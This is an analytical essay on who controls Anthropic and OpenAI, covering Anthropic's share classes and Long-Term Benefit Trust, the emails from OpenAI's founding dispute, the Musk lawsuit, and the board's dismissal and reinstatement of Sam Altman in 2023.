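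Some of these investors have power that does not depend on votes. Five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and suppliers' contracts cover matters such as unpaid rent and when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. AMD, for example, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as it delivered and installed its chips. Delivery and installation are far easier to check than the arrival of AGI. Zinner points out that there is no evidence that a supplier has used such rights to pressure Anthropic.

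Anthropic also put about 5% of its shares into its Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price of $83, the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion. They are Class N shares, so they give the fund money but no control.

### When founders disagree or leave

Seven people own the company that holds the Class F share: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

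If a majority of the remaining founders agree, they cast the whole 50.1%. Otherwise, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary stockholders decide the outcome. For example, if three founders support a stockholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, the founders have no majority. If Class A holders then vote 60% to 40% in favour, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the proposal passes.

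The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. With three left, two would be a majority and could control half the general vote.

After that, stockholders would elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a republished Reuters report. This would slow a takeover, because a hostile buyer could not replace every director in one election. The Trust's share does not expire, so the trustees could keep electing a majority.

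Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone who does not support its mission could end up with the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but that would be weaker protection because PBC directors have wide discretion over how to balance the mission against profit.

None of these arrangements is tied to an AGI date, but who controls Anthropic when AGI arrives depends on when that happens. Most of the founders will probably still be there if it arrives by 2030, whereas the trustees and ordinary stockholders will probably share control if it arrives in 2060. People with short timelines should therefore care mainly about the founders' judgment, and those with long timelines more about how the trustees choose their successors.

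### Who can overrule the Trust now

The Trust can freely choose directors for only three of its four seats, because the fourth is for a "designated" director. If the trustees elect someone to that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's summary of a TechCrunch report. Zinner's chart of the final prospectus also shows an extra approval requirement for one of the Trust's seats.

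The trustees can choose three directors freely and the founders can choose three, so the designated director could decide any dispute between them. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on the committee that can challenge the trustees' choice. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but it exempts Anthropic because the Trust controls most of the board, and this exemption has made it easier for a founder to serve on the committee.

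The committee cannot fill the seat with its own candidate just by refusing to approve the Trust's, but a long dispute could leave the seat empty. If the old rule about ties still applied after the listing, Dario Amodei would then have the deciding vote whenever the six remaining directors split evenly.

Anthropic has now given employees a formal vote, though they are an odd choice of referee. Many know far more about Anthropic's models than an outside trustee could, and some may have joined because they worry about AI. But most probably also own shares, so a director who wanted to delay a valuable model could cost them money. The Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift considered employees with valuable equity one of the main threats to a lab's mission.

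In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outside investors have much less power than under the 2024 certificate. They cannot win a general vote without the founders, because everyone else combined has only 49.9% of the votes.

The people now best placed to overrule the Trust are therefore those who run the company. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter had praised Anthropic for giving investors a "kill switch" against overzealous trustees, while critics feared that investors would use it to protect their profits. The change is reassuring if you think investors would push a careful management team into recklessness, but less so if you think managers who expect AGI within a few years might themselves need restraining.

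### Are these the right trustees?

Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI. Of the first five, Christiano was an alignment researcher, Matheny ran RAND and the other three ran nonprofits. By the time of the listing, the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, a global health specialist. The others were the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

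The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic says the Trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety as well as national security, public policy and social enterprise, so the trustees could have filled the vacancy with a safety researcher.

A reasonable defence of the current group is that trustees choose directors, which calls for good judgment about people more than technical skill. Bernanke has made decisions in a financial crisis, and Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. They can ask experts to explain a safety test, but they must know when to ask. The case for appointing an AI safety specialist is strongest if timelines are as short as Amodei expects, because the trustees would have little time to learn.

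Frazier called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He pointed out that the founders helped choose the first trustees. This could preserve Anthropic's mission or make the trustees less independent. Because trustees choose their successors, the founders' early influence could last for years, although almost all of the first trustees have already left.

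Secrecy makes the risk harder to judge. In early October 2026, loops complained that the public could not read either the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement to which the Trust was apparently a party. The voting agreement might even require the trustees to vote for particular directors, though loops had no evidence that it did. Loops thought Anthropic might publish both documents as part of the listing.

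AI Lab Watch also worried about a term that lets the company and some stockholders enforce the trust agreement, because they might use it to control the trustees. An adviser later told its author that such terms are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. The author had not verified this, but it is plausible, since a purpose trust has no named beneficiaries who could sue. AI Lab Watch found no major problems in the 2024 certificate and thought the certificate's protections were consistent with a real attempt to make the Trust independent.

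Anthropic's listing will test that independence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put the structure under increasing pressure. Everyone will be able to see from the daily share price how much a cautious decision has cost, but not the disasters it may have prevented.

### Automating AI research and slowing down alone

Anthropic's October filing describes a business plan that relies on rapid progress. In Mowshowitz's reading, the plan centers on "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a registration statement, so the filing is stronger evidence of what the company expects than a podcast remark, but it does not commit Anthropic to a date.

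Anthropic will not slow down alone. Mowshowitz reports that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it regardless of what its rivals do, but that it thinks other measures for "pacing the frontier" must apply to the whole industry. OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment was much more demanding.

Anthropic's financial commitments alone would not prevent a pause. It has contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. But by Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. It could probably afford to slow down for a year, though the cost would rise quickly after that.

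The main argument against Anthropic pausing alone is that a less careful company might get ahead. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-month pause would leave it three months behind. People who expect AGI in two years have the strongest reason both to want a pause and to fear this result. Someone who expects it in twenty years could assume that Anthropic would have time to catch up.

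Because Anthropic is a PBC, its directors could legally decide to pause anyway. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing the company played down both the danger from AI and its willingness to pay for safety, perhaps to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the directors may be more willing to pause than the filing suggests.

If they refused, the trustees would have to win the dispute over the designated seat and fill the other three to replace a majority of the board. The trustees took 17 months to assemble their first majority, and they may have only weeks to assemble another if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

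## Emails and testimony from OpenAI's founding dispute

Seven of Anthropic's founders share one block of votes, so none controls the company alone. In 2017, OpenAI's founders tried and failed to agree on who would control AGI. Elon Musk's lawsuit later made many of their private emails and notes public. *OpenAI email archives*, a forum post, compiles messages from the court exhibits and OpenAI's blog posts.

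Most of the messages passed between Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, and Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, also wrote important ones. The table shows whether each writer connected a choice about OpenAI's structure or funding to a date for AGI, to cost or to someone's personal power.

| Date | Document | Choice under discussion | Date for AGI | Cost | Personal power |
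|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman to Musk | A foundation that five people oversee | No | No | Yes |
| November 2015 | Musk to Altman | An ordinary company beside a nonprofit | No | No | No |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever to Musk and Brockman | Raising large amounts of capital | Yes | Yes | No |
| 11 August 2017 | Musk to the other founders | The "next step" | No | No | No |
| 28 August 2017 | Zilis to Musk | Ending one person's control after two or three years | Not openly | Yes | Yes |
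| 13 September 2017 | Musk to Sutskever | Board seats | No | No | Yes |
| 20 September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever to Musk and Altman | Objecting to Musk's terms | No | No | Yes |
| 6 November 2017 | Brockman's journal | A for-profit without Musk | No | Yes | Yes |
| 31 January 2018 | Karpathy to Musk | Attaching OpenAI to Tesla | No | Yes | No |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman to Musk | Expanding OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |

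### Choosing a nonprofit in 2015

In May 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that they start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A nonprofit would make sure the technology belonged to the world. In June he proposed that five people oversee it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology founders. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman ran, so that their pay would not depend on what they built.

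Musk agreed at first, but in November he wrote that the structure "doesn't seem optimal". He preferred an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it, because he thought paying people a nonprofit salary and Y Combinator shares would confuse their incentives. Altman also wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has a similar power.

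Neither man said when he expected AGI, and they were more worried about who would build it. Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). That is a reason to start a rival to Google, but it doesn't explain why the rival had to be a charity.

The founders discussed timing after they set up the nonprofit. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". This policy depended on how near AGI was, but neither of them said how they would judge that.

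The next month, Musk guessed that DeepMind, Google's AI company, would probably see its chance of success pass 10% within two to three years, though it might not pass 50%. He added that overestimating competitors was far better than underestimating them, so his guess may have been higher than what he believed. He used the guess to argue for urgent hiring. Two days later, Brockman asked him how much to pay researchers, and Musk told him to offer more.

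### The cost of AGI

In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman the most detailed forecast in the emails. He expected AI hardware to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he wrote, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment, if researchers had the right algorithm. Finding it would take another two to four years. His early estimate for AGI was therefore between 2023 and 2025.

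Sutskever thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware and asked the others to discuss how to raise the money. The next day, Brockman told Zilis that he, Sutskever and Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure.

Sutskever's message is close to the best kind of evidence that a timeline shaped a company, because he wrote it privately, before OpenAI had a for-profit arm, and used his prediction of AGI to argue for raising capital. But he did not argue for a profit cap or any other particular term, and Brockman said only that they had "a number of reasons" for reconsidering the nonprofit.

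OpenAI did not need billions immediately. Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $6 million to run for a year. In November Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed no more than $150 million for 2018 and wrote that more money would not make it move faster.

How soon OpenAI would need billions therefore depended on when AGI was likely to arrive. Suppose it spent $12 million on hardware in the first year and $10 billion in total before building AGI. If AGI were seven years away, its spending would have to nearly triple every year. If AGI were 30 years away, spending would have to grow by only about 18% a year, which donors could probably have covered for at least a decade. So OpenAI's need for capital in 2017 resulted partly from Sutskever's timeline.

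Some of his other predictions were much too optimistic. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. He also wrote that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system. That deadline passed within weeks, giving his colleagues a reason to doubt his dates, and researchers have still not solved the problem.

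### "The triggering event"

On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote to the other founders, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

In the published part of the email, Musk did not attribute this to AGI getting closer. OpenAI (2024), which published the message to support its case against him, blacked out the line before. Musk and Brockman had already started discussing a new structure a month before the match. In July, Musk read that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called this "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to become a for-profit in 2018 and later a government project, at a date he marked with two question marks.

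The victory may have mattered mainly because it would impress investors. In his November journal, Brockman guessed that raising money would be completely different after OpenAI had shown off a robot hand and won the five-player version of Dota. Such demonstrations can help a company raise money even if its leaders have not changed their forecasts.

Better evidence that Dota affected timelines comes from the following spring. In April 2018, after speaking to Altman, Zilis told Musk that the Dota software's rapid improvement was making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. In the same message, she said Altman wanted to sell equity with a fixed maximum return. He already had this idea in March, when she described a cap of 50 times the investment. The worry about Dota therefore probably did not inspire the cap, though it could have made the founders more eager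 to raise money quickly.

### Musk's terms

Zilis summarised Brockman and Sutskever's concerns for Musk in late August. They wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion initially, and would accept Musk having nearly full control at first if he spent enough time on the company. Their one firm demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk would have to share power after the first two or three years.

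This time limit fits Sutskever's forecast well, since Musk's control would have ended in 2019 or 2020, before the earliest date Sutskever saw a real chance of AGI. If they had expected AGI in the 2050s, they would have had less reason to insist on such an early deadline. But Zilis did not explain how they chose it, and cofounders often want a dominant partner's control to end after a few years. Musk found the memo "very annoying" and suggested that they start their own company.

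The talks continued. According to Zilis, Musk insisted on owning 50% to 60% of the new company. On 13 September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors, while he expected Brockman, Sutskever and Altman to hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow:

| Size of board | Directors Musk appoints | Musk's share of votes |
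|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% |

However, adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Once Musk had filled his four seats, his appointees could have blocked any expansion of the board beyond seven, so he could have kept control indefinitely despite his promise to give it up.

Musk may not have planned this. He called the proposal approximately right, asked whether it seemed reasonable and said he was too tired to complicate things. Two days later, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the new business. According to call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Sutskever suggested a company bound to OpenAI's mission. Musk had not heard of a "B-corp", as the founders called it, until Altman mentioned it.

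### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk the structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want it, but they had watched him insist on being chief executive while saying he hated the job. They thought he would be even less willing to give up power as the company made progress. He had told them their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter more than any individual once it had made that progress.

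They gave no date, and their argument would apply equally to AGI in 2025 or 2075, but they connected their change of mind to how seriously they took AGI. They admitted that they had been thinking about the money they might make in two or three years and had neglected the question of control. They compared this to AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

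The objection is more convincing because raising it put OpenAI's funding at risk. Musk, OpenAI's main source of cash, replied within minutes that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying at the nonprofit, because he did not want to provide "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Brockman and Sutskever were also suspicious of Altman. In the same email, they asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why he cared so much about being chief executive. According to reporting quoted by thezvi, he secretly agreed with them that he would get the title but would resign in certain circumstances. Such a private promise would have been much harder to enforce than a rule about board seats.

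### Brockman's journal

Brockman's private notes suggest that he also had financial reasons to object to Musk's terms. In September 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reported that he thought accepting the terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". When lawyers questioned him before the trial, he called wealth a secondary motivation but said "it definitely mattered" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition*, 2026). His stake had grown to almost $30 billion by May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

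The fear of an AGI dictatorship could still have been sincere. Brockman and Sutskever would have been better off without Musk for both reasons, so we can't tell from their decision which one mattered more.

By 6 November Brockman had concluded that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". His second choice was a well-funded nonprofit, and his third was for the two of them to quit and start again. He thought it would be a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit if they became a for-profit three months later. He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

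Musk was unwilling to spend more of his fortune on OpenAI because he wanted it for a settlement on Mars. In the same entry, Brockman asked why Musk would hold back if he really thought AGI would come first and "change everything". Musk may have had other reasons, such as doubting that OpenAI could succeed. But a founder's spending is a useful check on how seriously he takes his forecasts, and even people who knew Musk well were unsure how much his talk of AGI affected his decisions.

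### Could OpenAI catch Google?

After the talks failed, the founders disagreed about whether donations would be enough. Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Musk told Brockman that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard the $10 billion figure.

In January 2018 Karpathy wrote to Musk that computing power was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient, and that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. If OpenAI kept publishing its research, it might even help Google for free. He thought developing a product would distract OpenAI's researchers, and investors might push it in the wrong direction. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could pay for the research by selling self-driving cars. He could see no other way to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital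 within a decade".

Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He gave them two options, a major expansion of either OpenAI or Tesla's AI work, and soon wrote that only Tesla had any hope. That December he wrote that unless OpenAI changed dramatically, its chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

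Musk would have gained control of OpenAI's research if the others had accepted his pessimism and joined Tesla, but he may still have been sincere. He left OpenAI's board the next month, as someone who expected it to fail might. He correctly predicted that OpenAI would need billions, though he was wrong about its prospects.

Brockman replied that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might happen in ten years or less. He said some of these people were willing to donate, but there was a "very large appetite" for investing. He still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit.

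Brockman was using an AGI timeline to raise money and reported that it attracted investors more than donors. Timelines could therefore have pushed OpenAI towards a for-profit structure by making the founders expect to need more money and by making outsiders willing to provide it in return for a share of the profits. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company 14 months later.

### Joshua Achiam's challenge to Musk

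Musk explained his departure to 50 or 60 employees in February 2018. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified at the trial that Musk said Tesla would compete with OpenAI for engineers. Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI aggressively because he feared that another company would build it first and misuse it. Achiam told him the approach was unsafe and "reckless". "He snapped and called me a jackass," Achiam told the jury, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Dario Amodei and another colleague gave Achiam a joke trophy for standing up for safety.

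In court, Musk denied calling anyone a jackass but said he might have told someone not to be one (Lopatto, 2026). Achiam was recalling a conversation from eight years earlier, and his shares in OpenAI were worth more than $10 million. The trophy suggests that colleagues remembered the argument, but the judge did not admit it into evidence.

Emails from the time support the more important part of his account. Three weeks before he left, Musk demanded "immediate and dramatic action" to keep up with Google. Brockman answered that OpenAI should not be willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Both men thought a competitor might build AGI first, but Musk concluded that OpenAI had to hurry, while Brockman concluded that it also had to avoid a reckless race.

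OpenAI put Brockman's worry into the Charter that April. There is no evidence that Achiam's challenge influenced it. On 2 April Altman sent Musk a draft that defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable *creative* work. OpenAI removed "creative" before publication. Under the draft definition, AGI might have arrived on a different date, because routine office work and most manual labour would not have counted.

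### What the lawyers left out

Both sides quoted these records selectively. Musk's lawyers wrote that he wanted OpenAI to remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. In the full call notes, which OpenAI published in reply, he asked how to "transition from non-profit" to a company that would be essentially philanthropic.

OpenAI was selective too. Its December 2024 collection emphasises Musk's demands for control but leaves out Altman's 2015 plan for five overseers, Zilis's August memo and her note about Dota and timelines. OpenAI also says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would cost billions. The earliest email it quotes with such a figure is Sutskever's from July, although it says he had made the point before.

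A reader of *OpenAI email archives* noticed that one sentence in Brockman and Sutskever's September email differs between the court exhibit and OpenAI's version, so at least one of the published texts is not an exact copy. The difference doesn't affect their argument about control.

The trial also gave witnesses little reason to discuss timelines, because neither side needed to prove when anyone had expected AGI. Musk presented himself as a defender of AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had accepted a for-profit when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them before the lawsuit, but the founders were often trying to persuade one another. Brockman's journal avoids that problem because he wrote it for himself.

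### The verdict and the appeal

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years. He argued that his donations created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman breached it and enriched themselves. Early in the case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. In that ruling, she called the emails "highly suggestive", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but considered it "a toss-up" whether a trust existed.

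The judge split the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase, with the second to be held only if Musk won. She also limited the jury to an advisory role, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reports. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026), including the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations (Goldman).

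The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether the founders had changed its structure because of AGI, money or power. OpenAI later described the result as a verdict against Musk "that the court has affirmed", referring to the trial court's acceptance of its own jury's advice.

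Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The appeal seems unlikely to succeed, because the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Law professor Shubha Ghosh also thought such an appeal would rarely succeed, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*.

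Even if Musk wins an appeal over timing, the appeals court would probably send the case back rather than decide for itself whether OpenAI broke its promises. No appeal ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026. Musk also had unresolved antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft from the same lawsuit, and in July MLex considered it unclear whether they would progress.

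## Boardroom conflicts and resignations since 2020

Musk's lawyers also used the 2026 trial to question former OpenAI directors and executives about the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, and it reinstated him four days later. In the other conflicts since 2020, the dissenters were mostly employees, who could argue with their bosses, resign or go public.

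| Date | Conflict | Dissenters' formal power | What they said about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI | None over the board | No dated forecast known |
| November 2023 | Directors dismiss Altman | Could dismiss the chief executive | Sutskever had written that superintelligence might come by the end of the decade |
| 2024 | Safety researchers leave OpenAI | None | One thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI |
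| July 2026 | Employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | None as signatories | A slowdown may become necessary |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | None | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| October 2026 | David Robinson leaves OpenAI | None | No date |

### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI

Dario and Daniela Amodei left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues the next year. Drew, a reporter for The Information, attributes the split to differences over how to run an AI startup given the technology's pace and potential risks. According to Lawfare, Dario Amodei feared that OpenAI did not take AI's downsides seriously enough.

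Neither account gives a date for AGI, and the two sides probably did not disagree about one. In 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might come within ten years. The leaders who stayed at OpenAI therefore took short timelines seriously too.

The conflict was also over jobs. In a 2023 memo for OpenAI's directors, Sutskever said that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever later testified that he did not know exactly what the conditions were, but that his overall sense was that they were unfair.

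In 2019, Amodei asked Altman to protect the stop-and-assist commitment, but later found that Microsoft's contract allowed Microsoft to block a merger. As an employee, he could not enforce his demands, and resigning was the only step he could take without anyone's agreement.

Beliefs about AGI timelines explain the founding of Anthropic better than they explain its founders' departure from OpenAI, because those who left and those who stayed probably both expected AGI fairly early. Anthropic has called its work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier. Someone who expected AGI in forty years could have studied its dangers at a university and would not have needed to train leading models right away.

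The founders do not seem to have left to slow AI down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that slowing down made little sense even in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He planned to change other companies by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

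### How the votes against Altman came together

OpenAI's board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. This became feasible only after several directors left for unrelated reasons and most of those who remained were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. The timing of the dismissal therefore depended on who sat on the board and did not require a change in anyone's AGI timeline.

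Toner testified in court that the conflict began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). When the independent directors then asked Sutskever for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever used a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he did not tell Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

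He did little to check the memo and did not speak to several of the people it named. When a lawyer asked him why, he said it had not occurred to him. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit as company president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Murati became interim chief executive. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors then heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

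Over the weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had suggested it. He recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei in which Anthropic expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. The other directors were a lot more supportive, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended very quickly. A merger would have put one of OpenAI's closest rivals in charge of its research, which resembles what the Charter promised in some circumstances, but Sutskever's account does not mention the Charter.

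Sutskever described another meeting, in which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case.

On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America recounts. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors resigned.

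The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed on, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers.

### Why the directors lost

Nobody could legally overrule the directors, but the directors could not force anyone to work for them.

Many employees had equity, and OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of it at a valuation of about $86 billion. They stood to lose this money if the company fell apart. Normally they would also have lost money by resigning, so a threat of mass resignation would have been hard to believe. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because staff could continue the same work under the same boss with plenty of computing power. Each signature also made it safer for the next person to sign, since few people would want to stay at a company that everyone else was leaving.

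Not everyone who supported Altman's return did so for money. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about his equity. He said he backed the return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. Murati had given Sutskever much of his evidence, but she supported the return for a similar reason, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

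A hypothetical example shows how the employees' threat to leave put pressure on the board. Suppose a director values an intact OpenAI without Altman at 10, OpenAI with Altman back in charge at 4, and an empty company at 1. If the staff would leave with probability p unless Altman returned, keeping him out has an expected value of 10(1 − p) + p = 10 − 9p, which is more than 4 only if p is below two-thirds. On Friday the directors probably thought p was small. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". By Monday over 90% of them were threatening to leave, so it was hard to believe that p was below two-thirds.

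Toner may have preferred an empty company to one run by Altman, in which case no number of signatures would have changed her mind. This is a reasonable position for someone who thinks the charity's main job is to prevent dangerous AGI. But Microsoft's offer weakened the argument for it, because the staff would have started work on AGI again under Altman at a company that no charity controlled.

The outcome fits the prediction that a board will usually lose to a chief executive backed by employees and the main computing supplier. Fortune (2024) reported that Nadella openly backed Altman.

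### Was it a fight over safety and speed?

The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate Altman's dismissal, attributed it to a breakdown in trust. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the directors had not dismissed Altman over unsafe products, the company's finances or how fast it was developing AI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports. These findings contradict a popular account of the crisis, in which cautious directors tried to stop Altman from rushing towards AGI.

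According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers found that the old board acted in a hurry, gave key stakeholders no warning, made no full inquiry and did not let Altman answer its concerns. They also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

OpenAI published this summary but not the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Both facts are reasons for caution about the review, though Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the two directors' independence.

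The former directors' testimony in 2026 mostly supports the review. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. She had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

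Concerns about trust and safety overlap more than the summary suggests. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Peters (2026) reports Murati's testimony about OpenAI's deployment safety board, which assessed models before release. Murati said Altman told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board, and that this was false. Sutskever included the episode in his memo. If Altman lied, he gave the directors reason both to distrust him and to worry about safety.

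McCauley came closest to linking the dismissal to a timeline. She testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", but she gave no date. Directors who expected AI to change little might have tolerated an evasive chief executive for longer, though directors of ordinary companies also dismiss chief executives they think are lying to them.

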